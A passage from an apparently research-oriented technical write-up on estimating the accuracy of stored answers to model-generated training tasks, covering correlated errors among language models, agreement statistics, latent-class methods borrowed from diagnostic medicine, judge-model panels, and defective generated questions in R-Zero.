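| Both right | 43 | 62 | 62.6 | 63 |
| Only the stored answer right | 0 | 10 | 15.6 | 20 |
| Only the reference model right | 37 | 18 | 17.4 | 17 |
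| Same wrong answer | 20 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Different wrong answers | 0 | 9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| **Correct stored answers** | **43** | **72** | **78.2** | **83** |

Shared errors lower the true figure further. The reference model gets 20 tasks wrong. If the stored answer repeats the mistake on 10 of them, there are only 10 left on which the stored answer alone could be right, so answer accuracy can't exceed 63%. In general,

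$$a \le A + (1-b) - 2w,$$

so each additional point of shared error lowers the ceiling by two points. Once the stored answers repeat more than half of the reference model's mistakes, the agreement rate overstates accuracy.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found this kind of overstatement when they used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions to score other models. The scores of models less accurate than the judge were too high. On four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same option about 60% of the time on average. If errors were independent, a $c$ of 0.6 would inflate scores only for models with an accuracy below 37.5%. The inflation continued up to the judge's much higher accuracy, which suggests that the models also tend to fail on the same questions.

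### When no answer is right

Neither model can be right about an invalid task, but their answers can still match, as when both divide 64 students by 32.5. Suppose that 20% of the tasks are invalid and the two answers match on half of those. These matches account for 10 of the 63 percentage points of agreement. The other 53 points come from the valid tasks, so the agreement rate on valid tasks is 66%. If $b$ is 0.80 on valid tasks and $c$ is 0.10, the stored answers are right on 82% of the valid tasks, or 66% of all tasks. An auditor who didn't know about the invalid tasks would estimate that the stored answers were right on 78% of all tasks.

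The identity $a - A = u - w$ still holds if every answer to an invalid task counts as wrong. But the reference model's accuracy then drops from 80% to 64%, and the bound widens from 20 to 36 points on either side of the agreement rate. Scores on a benchmark of mostly valid questions wouldn't reveal this drop. Tasks with several correct answers cause the opposite problem, because two correct answers can differ and count as a disagreement.

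### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Lucky matches inflated the scores of the weakest generators in *QOG*. They are even more common with yes/no questions, where coin tosses would match the reference model's answers about half the time. The independence formula accounts for lucky matches if $c$ is set correctly. Two wrong answers to a yes/no question are always the same, so $c$ is 1. With four options, $c$ is 1/3 if the wrong options are equally tempting. For an agreement rate of 63% and a reference model that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives an answer accuracy of 77% for four-option questions and 72% for yes/no questions.

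Models may also favour certain answers. If two models each say yes to 90% of questions without regard to their content, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between human raters, subtracts the agreement that such habits would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A-A_e}{1-A_e}, \qquad A_e = \sum_k p_k q_k,$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of tasks on which the two models give answer $k$. In this example $A_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is zero, as it should be.

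Kappa does not estimate accuracy, though. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options, agree 65% of the time and have a kappa of 0.54. Kappa also depends on the mix of true answers, as Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of methods for medical data with classification errors. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes/no questions wrong, independently and regardless of the true answer. If half of the true answers are yes, kappa is 0.64. If only a tenth are, kappa is 0.39, although both models are still 90% accurate.

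Shared errors are a bigger problem than lucky matches, because kappa corrects for lucky matches but treats a match on a wrong answer like a match on a right one. Lucky matches are rare on open numerical questions, so the correction makes very little difference there. Kim and colleagues describe a newer similarity measure by Goel and colleagues that adjusts for the models' accuracy, but that accuracy is what an audit of generated tasks is meant to measure.

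### Imperfect reference standards in medicine

Medical researchers often face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing it with an established one that also makes errors. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) notes that treating the established test as error-free leads researchers to overestimate the new test's error rates. Latent-class models avoid this by treating each patient's true condition as unknown and estimating it together with the error rates of the tests.

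Giving two imperfect tests to one group of patients doesn't provide enough information to work out how many are infected or how accurate each test is. Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, discuss a study of 162 Cambodian refugees in Canada who had two tests for a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive for 25% of them and a blood test for 77%. The share infected would be 25% if the stool examination was perfect and 77% if the blood test was, and the results are even consistent with everyone having the worm. Testing more refugees would not have resolved this, because two yes/no tests supply only three independent figures and there are five unknowns: the share of people infected, and each test's false positive and false negative rates.

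Hui and Walter solved the problem by using two groups with different rates of disease. This gives six figures for six unknowns, provided that each test has the same error rates in both groups and that the two tests' errors are independent among people with the same true condition. The second requirement is called *conditional independence*. They compared two tuberculosis tests in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture, the tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3%. This match is encouraging, although the confirmed cases came from the same sanatorium study. It is also a little surprising, because both were skin tests, and Hui and Walter write that independence is reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test.

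An auditor could apply this method by having two judge models mark the stored answers from two rounds of training as correct or wrong. The share of wrong stored answers, which can differ between rounds, takes the place of the share of people with the disease. But the judges would need the same error rates in both rounds, which is unlikely if the questions get harder. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the material it reads, so they don't generally carry over from one agent's work to another's.

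Three tests are enough for a single group, because they supply seven figures for seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, provided a general method that also works with more than two categories. It starts with a guess at each item's true category, often the majority opinion. It then estimates how often each observer mistakes one category for another, and uses these error rates to revise the guesses:

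$$P(\text{item } i \text{ is in category } k) \;\propto\; p_k \prod_j \pi^{(j)}_{k,\,x_{ij}}.$$

Here $p_k$ is the estimated share of items in category $k$, and $\pi^{(j)}_{k,x_{ij}}$ is the estimated chance that observer $j$ gives the label $x_{ij}$ to an item in that category. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Multiplying the observers' probabilities is only justified if their errors are independent given the item's true category. The method also needs categories that mean the same thing for every item, such as "yes" and "no". Numerical answers don't meet this requirement, because an answer of 40 to the bakery problem is unrelated to an answer of 40 to another problem.

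For open numerical questions, an auditor can use a simpler calculation with two reference models. If errors are independent and wrong answers never coincide, each pair's agreement rate is the product of the two accuracies. With the stored answers as 1 and the reference models as 2 and 3,

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{A_{12}\,A_{13}}{A_{23}}}.$$

If the stored answers are 78% accurate and both reference models are 80% accurate, the stored answers agree with each reference model 62.4% of the time, and the reference models agree with each other 64% of the time. From these rates, the formula returns 78% as the accuracy of the stored answers.

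### What dependent errors do to the estimates

Now suppose that the two reference models learned from much of the same text. Each is still 80% accurate, but they fail on many of the same questions and sometimes give the same wrong answer, so they agree with each other 76% of the time. The formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 72% for the stored answers and 87% for the reference models, because it counts the models' shared mistakes as evidence that they are reliable.

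Statisticians have known about this effect for decades. In 1985 Vacek analysed Hui and Walter's design with a covariance term for dependent errors. If two tests detect a disease with probabilities $S_1$ and $S_2$, they both detect it with probability $S_1S_2 + \mathrm{cov}$, and the covariance is positive when they tend to miss the same cases. According to Torrance's *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (1994), Vacek's result shows that ignoring this term can make both tests look more accurate than they are and can bias the estimated rate of disease in either direction. In Torrance's own simulations of groups of three and four observers, the method usually underestimated the error rates of the observers whose errors were related and overestimated those of any independent observers in the group.

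Real data can leave it unclear whether one rater is less accurate than two others or the other two share errors. Walter and Irwig analysed three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 asbestos workers. Using a statistical model, they estimated that two of the radiologists missed about a quarter of the cases of thickened lung lining and that the third missed 36%. The third may have been a worse reader, but Walter and Irwig write that the figures are also consistent with the other two making correlated errors. An audit with two models from one company and one from another could produce the same pattern.

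Researchers disagree somewhat about how much dependent errors matter in practice. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives formulas for the three-test case and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. Torrance-Rynard and Walter (1997), in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, found that the bias was often fairly small but could be serious when a disease was rare and the tests produced many false positives. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests and found that wrongly assuming independence and treating an imperfect test as perfect both caused bias. R-Zero's audit did the latter by treating GPT-4o as a perfect annotator.

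Adding covariance terms to the model is the natural remedy, but according to Dendukuri and Joseph, the model then needs at least four tests to give a unique answer. With fewer, the analyst has to supply prior beliefs about the tests, and these still influence the result no matter how many patients take part.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, tried another approach. For yes/no classifiers with error rates $e_i$ and $e_j$ that are both wrong on a share $e_{ij}$ of the items, the agreement rate is

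$$A_{ij} = 1 - e_i - e_j + 2e_{ij}.$$

If three classifiers make independent errors and are more accurate than chance, their agreement rates determine their error rates exactly. When the errors are dependent, there are always more unknowns than equations, so Platanios and colleagues chose the solution in which the errors were as close to independent as the observed agreement allowed.

One test of the new method used programs that sorted noun phrases into categories such as "river" and "fruit". The programs relied on different clues, such as spelling or accompanying verbs, but their joint errors were still about nine times as common as independence would predict. Estimates of their error rates that assumed independence were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The new method, which also used a fourth program, was off by only 0.5 points.

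That result is impressive, but the programs were wrong on less than a tenth of the phrases in several categories, so even strongly dependent errors affected few phrases. On a harder task, matching brain activity to passages of a novel, the average error was 11 points with four classifiers and 4.4 with eight. Wrong stored answers are probably much more common in R-Zero's later rounds than errors in the noun-phrase data. If language models share many errors, the solution in which their errors are closest to independent may also be far from the truth.

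### Extensions to language models

Several recent papers apply latent-class methods to language models. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studies repeated judgements by one model. It found that judgements of the same item were strongly correlated for every model and prompt tested, and that a method assuming independence was biased and overconfident. It proposes a method that adds one parameter for the correlation. The accuracy of this method depends on how much more often the model accepts correct items than incorrect ones. A model that accepts a particular kind of wrong answer as readily as a right one will therefore be little help, even if it judges each item hundreds of times.

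Panels of different models have a similar weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the Dawid–Skene method, among others, to measure how uncertain a panel's verdicts are. The method assumes that judges' votes are independent given an item's true category, and without known answers it relies on majority votes to decide which of its two categories means "correct". A simpler measure, based on how the votes split, assigns zero uncertainty to any unanimous panel, even one that is wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Adding more models of the same kind would mostly make the wrong verdicts look more certain.

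*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids the independence assumption. Its method lists every set of error rates logically consistent with the judges' responses, including sets in which their errors are correlated. This gives a range, like the 43% to 83% above. Choosing a value within the range requires outside information about how often the models are wrong together, which could come from people grading a sample of answers.

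## How often models share the same wrong answer

Shared errors on generated tasks are hard to count because nobody knows for certain which answers are wrong. Benchmarks written by people come with an answer key, so researchers can count how often two models chose the same wrong answer.

### Two public leaderboards

The broadest count of shared wrong answers comes from Kim and colleagues, who used answers collected by two leaderboards. HuggingFace's leaderboard included 349 open models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's Helm leaderboard included 71 models from 15 companies and 14,042 four-option questions. The questions cover school and university subjects, from jurisprudence to abstract algebra.

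For each pair of models, the researchers kept only the questions that both got wrong and measured how often the two had picked the same option. Models guessing among the wrong options would match 12.7% of the time on HuggingFace and a third of the time on Helm, but the actual averages were 42.3% and 60%. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than guessing would predict.

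On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both failed on about 22% of all questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. An auditor who used one to check the other would find almost perfect agreement, although more than a fifth of the answers were wrong.

A regression showed which pairs of models matched most often. The table shows how many percentage points each factor adds to the matching rate, which is about 40% for a typical pair on HuggingFace and 60% on Helm.

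| Factor | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | – |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

Models of similar size also gave the same wrong answer more often on HuggingFace. On Helm, the models' accuracy mattered far more than which company made them, so two accurate models from different companies would typically share more of their errors than two average models from the same company.

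Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from human ratings was about 0.65. That is high, but the ratings are subjective, and some of the correlation may come from quirks of the human raters.

### Faulty keys and tempting options

Some answers that models share are marked wrong only because the question or its answer key is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used exam-style benchmark. All 37 models missed 160 of its more than 12,000 questions. If they had guessed, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong option. The actual share varied across the questions, spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. On seven questions,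 at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and for six of these, the key was wrong or the question had more than one correct option.

When many models agree on an answer that differs from the stored one, there is therefore reason to suspect the stored answer. Wrong keys also complicate the finding that accurate models share more errors, because two models that both give the true answer are then marked wrong together. Suppose a ten-option benchmark has the wrong key for 4% of its questions, and two models make independent mistakes. If each model is right half the time, both gave the true answer in about 4% of the questions they are both marked wrong on. If each is right 90% of the time, that share rises to about two thirds. Wrong keys could therefore explain part of why accurate models seem to share more errors, though probably not the high averages, which include many weak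 models.

A correct key doesn't remove every difficulty, because a question may have one wrong option that tempts almost everyone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this in a study of 38 models on ten benchmarks. Each model answered every question five times, which gives up to 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. Their measure is the share of pairs with the same wrong answer among all pairs in which at least one answer is wrong:

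$$\mathrm{CWA}=\frac{\sum_q\sum_{x\neq y_q} c_{1q}(x)\,c_{2q}(x)}{\sum_q\left[n_{1q}n_{2q}-c_{1q}(y_q)\,c_{2q}(y_q)\right]}.$$

Here $c_{1q}(x)$ is the number of times the first model gave answer $x$ to question $q$, $n_{1q}$ is its number of readable answers, and $y_q$ is the correct answer. For example, suppose the correct answer is A, the first model picks A twice and B three times, and the second picks A once and B four times. Of the 25 possible pairs of answers, 2 have both models choosing A and 12 have both choosing B. The measure excludes the 2 pairs where both are correct, so it is 12/23, or 52%. A single attempt from each model could have shown a shared error, a shared success or a disagreement.

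On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions, four pairs of models chosen to span the range had rates from 2.1% to 46.5%. These figures aren't comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%, because they also count questions that only one model got wrong. Still, the range is wide enough that the choice of reference model matters.

Tieman and Markou then subtracted the matches expected by chance, using the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question draws models to one particular wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess was between about 0.09 and 0.17, depending on how similar the models' writing was. They measured this similarity by how much less space two models' responses took up when compressed together rather than separately, after removing the effect of character frequencies. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference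 to the excess.

The corrected figure shows whether two models are unusually alike, but the raw figure matters more for an audit. This is because a wrong answer that every model tends to give inflates the agreement rate as much as one that only two tend to give.

### Similar judges and similar teachers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a similarity measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It resembles Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the models' accuracies:

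$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\mathrm{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\overline{\left(\tfrac{1}{k-1}\right)}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled from the probabilities it assigns to the options. $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities the models assign to the correct option, $k$ is the number of options, and the bar over the last term marks an average over questions. For the two independent, 80% accurate models that had a kappa of 0.54, CAPA is zero, as it should be for models that have only their accuracy in common. If they agreed on 75% of questions instead of 65%, CAPA would be 0.28.

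An older measure, error consistency, also adjusts for accuracy, but it treats two different wrong answers as agreement. CAPA avoids this, so an auditor could use it to compare candidate reference models on a benchmark with known answers.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models similar to themselves. They took 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that still make sense without the answer options and had 39 models answer them in free text. Nine judge models marked the answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

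All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Accuracy explains part of this, since better models are also more similar to a good judge. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65, and were generally lower for the largest judges.

Another experiment trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The strong models started at 75.1% accuracy on average and gained 7.4 points, although the weak models were only 4.1 points more accurate than the strong models had been before training. The more similar the two models' mistakes were, the smaller the gain, with a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. A reference model that shares the mistakes of the model it checks will likewise correct fewer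 of them.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. Mistakes were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so the researchers don't consider difficulty a major cause, but this check doesn't rule out faulty answer keys as a cause.

### Choosing a reference model

When a small model supplies the stored answers, a larger model from the same family is a convenient reference because it is stronger and probably formats its answers the same way. But it can look like a better check than it is. The table uses invented numbers for 100 tasks, 70 of which have correct stored answers.

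| Outcome | Same family, 85% accurate | Other developer, 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 69 | 62 |
| Only the stored answer right | 1 | 8 |
| Only the reference model right | 16 | 18 |
| Same wrong answer | 12 | 4 |
| Different wrong answers | 2 | 8 |
| **Agreement rate** | **81%** | **66%** |

The relative's agreement rate is 11 points too high, while the outsider's is 4 points too low. An auditor who saw only the two models' benchmark scores would wrongly choose the relative because it is the more accurate model.

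It is less clear how much family matters. On HuggingFace, sharing both a company and an architecture added about 14 points to the matching rate, while on Helm, sharing a company added about 2. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no distinguishable family effect among 15 models that estimated unknown quantities. Choosing a model from another developer is an easy precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independence. A model may also have learned from a rival company's outputs, and its name wouldn't show that.

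R-Zero's audits used references from outside the Solver's family. *Learning What to Practice* instead used Qwen3.8-Max to propose reference answers for a much smaller Qwen model, but people verified every answer and corrected the mistakes. This removes most of the risk of using a related model as the reference, but it requires the human work that an agreement audit is meant to save.

### Do several reference models help?

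Errors shared between models reduce the value of each additional one. If $N$ models have an average error correlation of $\rho$, they carry about as much information as

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten judge models, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. At the same correlation, three models are worth 2.1, and no number of models could be worth more than 4.8. The correlation was higher among the accurate frontier judges, even those from different providers. Ignoring it also made differences between systems look more certain than they were: in up to 28% of comparisons, a significant difference lost its significance once the analysis allowed for shared errors.

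Asking one model repeatedly has the same weakness. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which draws lessons from a mathematics competition for AI systems, calculates that eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent votes. Prompting each attempt to use a different strategy, such as working backwards, didn't fix this.

Even an unlimited number of models may leave a substantial error rate. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses equally accurate models answering two-option questions, with a common factor that makes their errors correlated. As the number of models grows, the error rate of the majority vote falls only to

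$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is each model's accuracy, $\rho$ now measures the strength of the common factor, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 80% accurate, the floor is 6% if $\rho$ is 0.3 and 12% if it is 0.5.

In some experiments, voting barely beat the best single model or did worse. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes this to correlated errors: models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but the correct answer was sometimes outvoted.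 The weaker models presumably also lowered the panel's score.

The best evidence for a panel comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which used four models from different families. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on 530 mathematics problems, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. On GPQA, the panel was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 problems, and a closer look confirmed four of these as real shared errors. In one, all four models treated a period of acceleration in the same way and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

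These results can be reconciled if a panel of models is better at identifying doubtful answers than at producing better ones. A majority vote can easily be less accurate than the panel's best model, but when models from different families disagree, at least one of them is wrong or the question is flawed. An auditor with two or three good reference models could therefore report a separate agreement rate for each and inspect the tasks on which the references disagree. A large gap between the rates would itself be a warning, as with R-Zero's GPT-4o and Gemini figures.

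If the panel votes, several models from one family shouldn't outvote everyone else. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a paper on models that interpret images, proposes that each family first vote internally and then cast a single vote. Its analysis suggests that this helps when the families differ in size, errors are more correlated within families than between them, and every family is right more often than not. The advantage disappears when the families are the same size.

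### From multiple choice to generated tasks

Most of these measurements come from multiple-choice questions written by people, whereas many generated tasks ask for a free-form answer. Models give the same wrong answer more often when they choose from a short list, especially if the question writers included plausible wrong options.

A model can favor certain options even without seeing the question. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine reading-comprehension problems without the passages they referred to, 1,200 times each. On three of them, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he also removed the questions and asked the model to pick an answer from the list, it still had strong preferences. If models share such preferences, this would inflate matching rates on multiple-choice benchmarks but not on tasks without options.

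Models probably often fail on the same tasks when answers are free-form, too. In the estimation study, the errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. Possible mistakes in the answer key affected only 5.5% of the questions and explained little of the error. The correlation means that the models tended to miss in the same direction, but they didn't necessarily give the same number.

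Correlated failures inflate an audit's agreement rate only when the wrong answers also match. On open numerical questions, the inflation may therefore be much smaller than one would expect from the 60% matching rate on Helm.

Models will sometimes share the same wrong answer, because some mistakes lead to one particular number. *Learning What to Practice* gives the example of finding the sum of all solutions to $\sqrt{x+6}=x$. Squaring both sides yields 3 and −2, but −2 doesn't satisfy the original equation, so the answer is 3. Any model that skips this check will add both numbers and answer 1. Generated tasks that depend on such a step could produce many shared errors, and a generator that learns to target a model's weaknesses may well write more of these tasks.

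Comparing a reference model's mistakes with the other model's stored answers would directly show how often the two made the same mistake. This would be fairly easy wherever people have already corrected the reference model's answers to generated tasks, as they did in that project.

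## Questions with no correct answer

An invalid task has no correct answer, but models usually give one anyway, and two models' answers can match. Consider this question:

> A pump delivers 8 litres of water a minute into an empty 120-litre tank with an open drain. How many minutes does the tank take to fill?

The question leaves out how fast the water drains. If the drain lets out a steady $d$ litres a minute, the tank fills in $120/(8-d)$ minutes, which is 20 minutes for $d=2$ and 30 for $d=4$. A model may ignore the drain, divide 120 by 8 and answer 15, even though any leak makes the true time longer. If the stored answer and the reference model's answer both ignore the drain, the audit records a match, and training rewards the learner for making the same mistake.

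The answers match here because the question has one obvious repair. *From Blind Solvers to Logical Thinkers* (Rahman, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which Lily gets 3 cookies, eats 5 and then gets 3 more. Many models compute 3 − 5 + 3 and answer 1. When the repair is less obvious, the answers can differ. Another question in the paper gives the same price, $932, for 8 pounds of feathers with 2 ounces of gold and for 14 pounds of feathers with 3 ounces of gold. It then asks for the price of 5 pounds of feathers and 5 ounces of gold. Three models answered $5,825, $1,160 and $3,883.33.

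The algebra gives the first of those answers, $5,825, but it also gives feathers a price of minus $233 a pound. Two models that solve the equations correctly without checking the price of feathers will therefore agree on that answer. On questions like this one, better algebra would raise the agreement rate without making any stored answer correct.

### Kinds of defect

The table lists the main kinds of defect, with invented examples. The shares come from the 1,317 invalid questions that Li and colleagues found in a sample of R-Zero's training questions.

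| Defect | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | A triangle has angles of 50°, 60° and 80°. Which side is longest? | 28.9% |
| No solution | Which whole number has a square of 7? | 27.5% |
| Ambiguity | How many whole numbers are there between 5 and 10? (Four, or six with the ends) | 23.9% |
| Missing information | The tank with the open drain | 13.7% |
| Malformed text | Find $f(3)$ if $f(x) = 2x +$ | 5.5% |
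| Other | – | 0.5% |

These categories overlap. A contradictory question usually has no solution, for example, and some benchmarks add a class for unrealistic questions, such as one that puts 64 students into groups of 32.5. Unrealistic questions probably produce the most agreement, because the arithmetic still gives one number. An ambiguous question is more likely to split the answers between its readings. These are guesses, because the tests below measure how often models notice a defect, not how often two models give the same answer to a defective question.

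### How often models notice

Rahman and colleagues took 2,000 valid competition problems and asked GPT-4 to make each one unsolvable. GPT-4 then tried to solve its altered version, read an explanation of the fault, and reported whether the problem was really faulty and whether it had noticed the fault while solving it. The researchers kept the 635 problems that GPT-4 judged faulty but had not noticed were faulty while solving them. Two people checked all 635 and confirmed only 363 as faulty. The other 272 (43%) had solutions, so GPT-4 had misjudged them.

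Ten models then tried to solve the 363 faulty problems, and GPT-4 graded whether each response pointed out the fault. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, at 33%, followed by GPT-4 at 31%. Llama-3-70B pointed out the fault in 7%, although it could solve half of the valid problems in the collection the faulty ones came from. These rates probably understate how often models catch faults, because the test contains only faults that GPT-4 had already missed once.

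A hint that the problem might be faulty raised the rate at which Gemini 1.5 Pro found the fault from 33% to 96%, and GPT-4's rate from 31% to 63%. So the models could often find the fault, but without the hint they usually missed it. In an ordinary agreement audit, the reference model is told to solve the question and gets no such hint.

Later tests examined validity directly. *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised version of the MathClean benchmark, with 2,000 sound questions and 2,000 defective ones. Three models rewrote school and competition problems using prompts designed to produce particular defects, and graduate students then solved and labelled every question. The defective half contains 500 questions for each of four defects: unclear expression, missing conditions, contradictions and unrealistic situations.

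Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best accuracy on the questions derived from school problems, at 76.3%, and o1 had the best on those derived from competition problems, at 76.4%. The newest models tested, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better. Skill at solving problems didn't help much either, since Qwen2.5-Math-72B, which is specialised in mathematics, scored about 4 to 5 points lower than the general Qwen2.5-72B.

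o1 accepted a geometry question that says an angle is "either 30° or 45°", although the other conditions fix the angle's size and contradict this. The model checked that the clause was plausible and that the nearby steps were consistent, but never compared the clause with everything else in the question. People also find contradictions like this hard to identify. On the competition-style questions, annotators' chance-corrected agreement about contradictions was 0.69, where 1 is perfect, the lowest for any kind of defect. Experts settled the disagreements, but some of the labels are probably still debatable.

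Most of these defects were planted on purpose. Shen, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step*, instead drew on 10,000 automatically generated questions to build ValiMath, a set of 2,147. Two rounds of human checking found 1,299 of them valid and 848 defective, and each defective question has a label for the step at which it fails. The steps are:

1. Is it a mathematics question, without stray instructions or a leaked answer?
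2. Is the language and notation free of errors?
3. Does each condition make sense alone? (A square plot with an area of −325 square metres fails here.)
4. Are the conditions consistent with one another?
5. Do they provide enough information to reach the answer?

About 31% of the defective questions fail at the first two steps. Some of these could still have a correct stored answer, because a leftover "please rewrite" or a spelling mistake doesn't change the mathematics. ValiMath's standard is therefore stricter than that of an audit that only requires each question to have one right answer.

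When asked directly whether each question was valid, o4-mini was right 73.3% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% and Qwen3-235B 69.2%. These scores are only 9 to 13 points above the 60.5% a model would get by accepting every question. When the models went through the five steps one by one, their scores rose to 79.2%, 76.0% and 78.2%, respectively. All the models in both benchmarks date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

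Different judges can also report quite different results for the same data set. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows what each judge would have reported about ValiMath using the five steps. According to the human labels, 60.5% of the questions are valid.

| Judge | Questions it called valid | Defective questions it accepted | Valid questions it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48% | 16% | 31% |
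| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 20% | 27% |
| o4-mini | 64% | 31% | 14% |

o4-mini's figure is the most accurate, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. It accepted almost a third of the defective questions.

Shen and colleagues also had several models vote, and their counts show that models tend to miss the same defects. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 137 of the 848 defective questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 166. Both accepted 95 of the same questions, when about 27 would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Requiring five models to accept a question unanimously still let 54 defective ones through and rejected half of the valid ones. A few of the 54 may be valid questions that the annotators mislabelled, which would make the overlap look larger than it is.

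### What happened to R-Zero's questions

The agreement rates in R-Zero's audits fell from round to round, possibly because the questions got harder. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li and colleagues tested another possible explanation, that fewer of the questions had an answer.

They ran R-Zero with the same 4-billion-parameter base model, sampled 200 questions from each of the first five rounds, and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge them. They told it to check every definition and condition, look for other reasonable readings, try to solve the question, and then put it into one of six categories. Only the first category, for questions that are complete and solvable and have a uniquely gradable answer, counted as valid.

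The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. With 200 questions per round, the margins of error are 5.9 and 6.8 points, so chance can't explain the decline. In a longer run the share recovered somewhat, to 49.0% in the tenth round.

The Solver trains on the questions that pass R-Zero's filter for middling self-consistency, and these were valid less often than the full set. In the fifth round, only 27.64% were valid. If GPT-5.6-Sol's verdicts are right, at least 72% of the stored answers in that round's training set cannot be correct, because their questions have no correct answer. If a reference model gave the stored answer to a third of those questions, those matches would add 24 points to the agreement rate.

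### Why the filter keeps defective questions

The filter is meant to select hard questions by keeping those on which the Solver's attempts disagree, but attempts also disagree when a question has two plausible readings. If a question asks how many whole numbers are "between 5 and 10", and the Solver is equally likely to include or exclude the end points, it will answer 6 about half the time and 4 the other half. The question passes the filter even though the counting is easy. Getting better at mathematics won't make the Solver's answers to it more consistent, whereas a valid question stops passing the filter once the Solver has learned to solve it. Contradictory questions behave similarly if different attempts use different conditions and ignore the rest.

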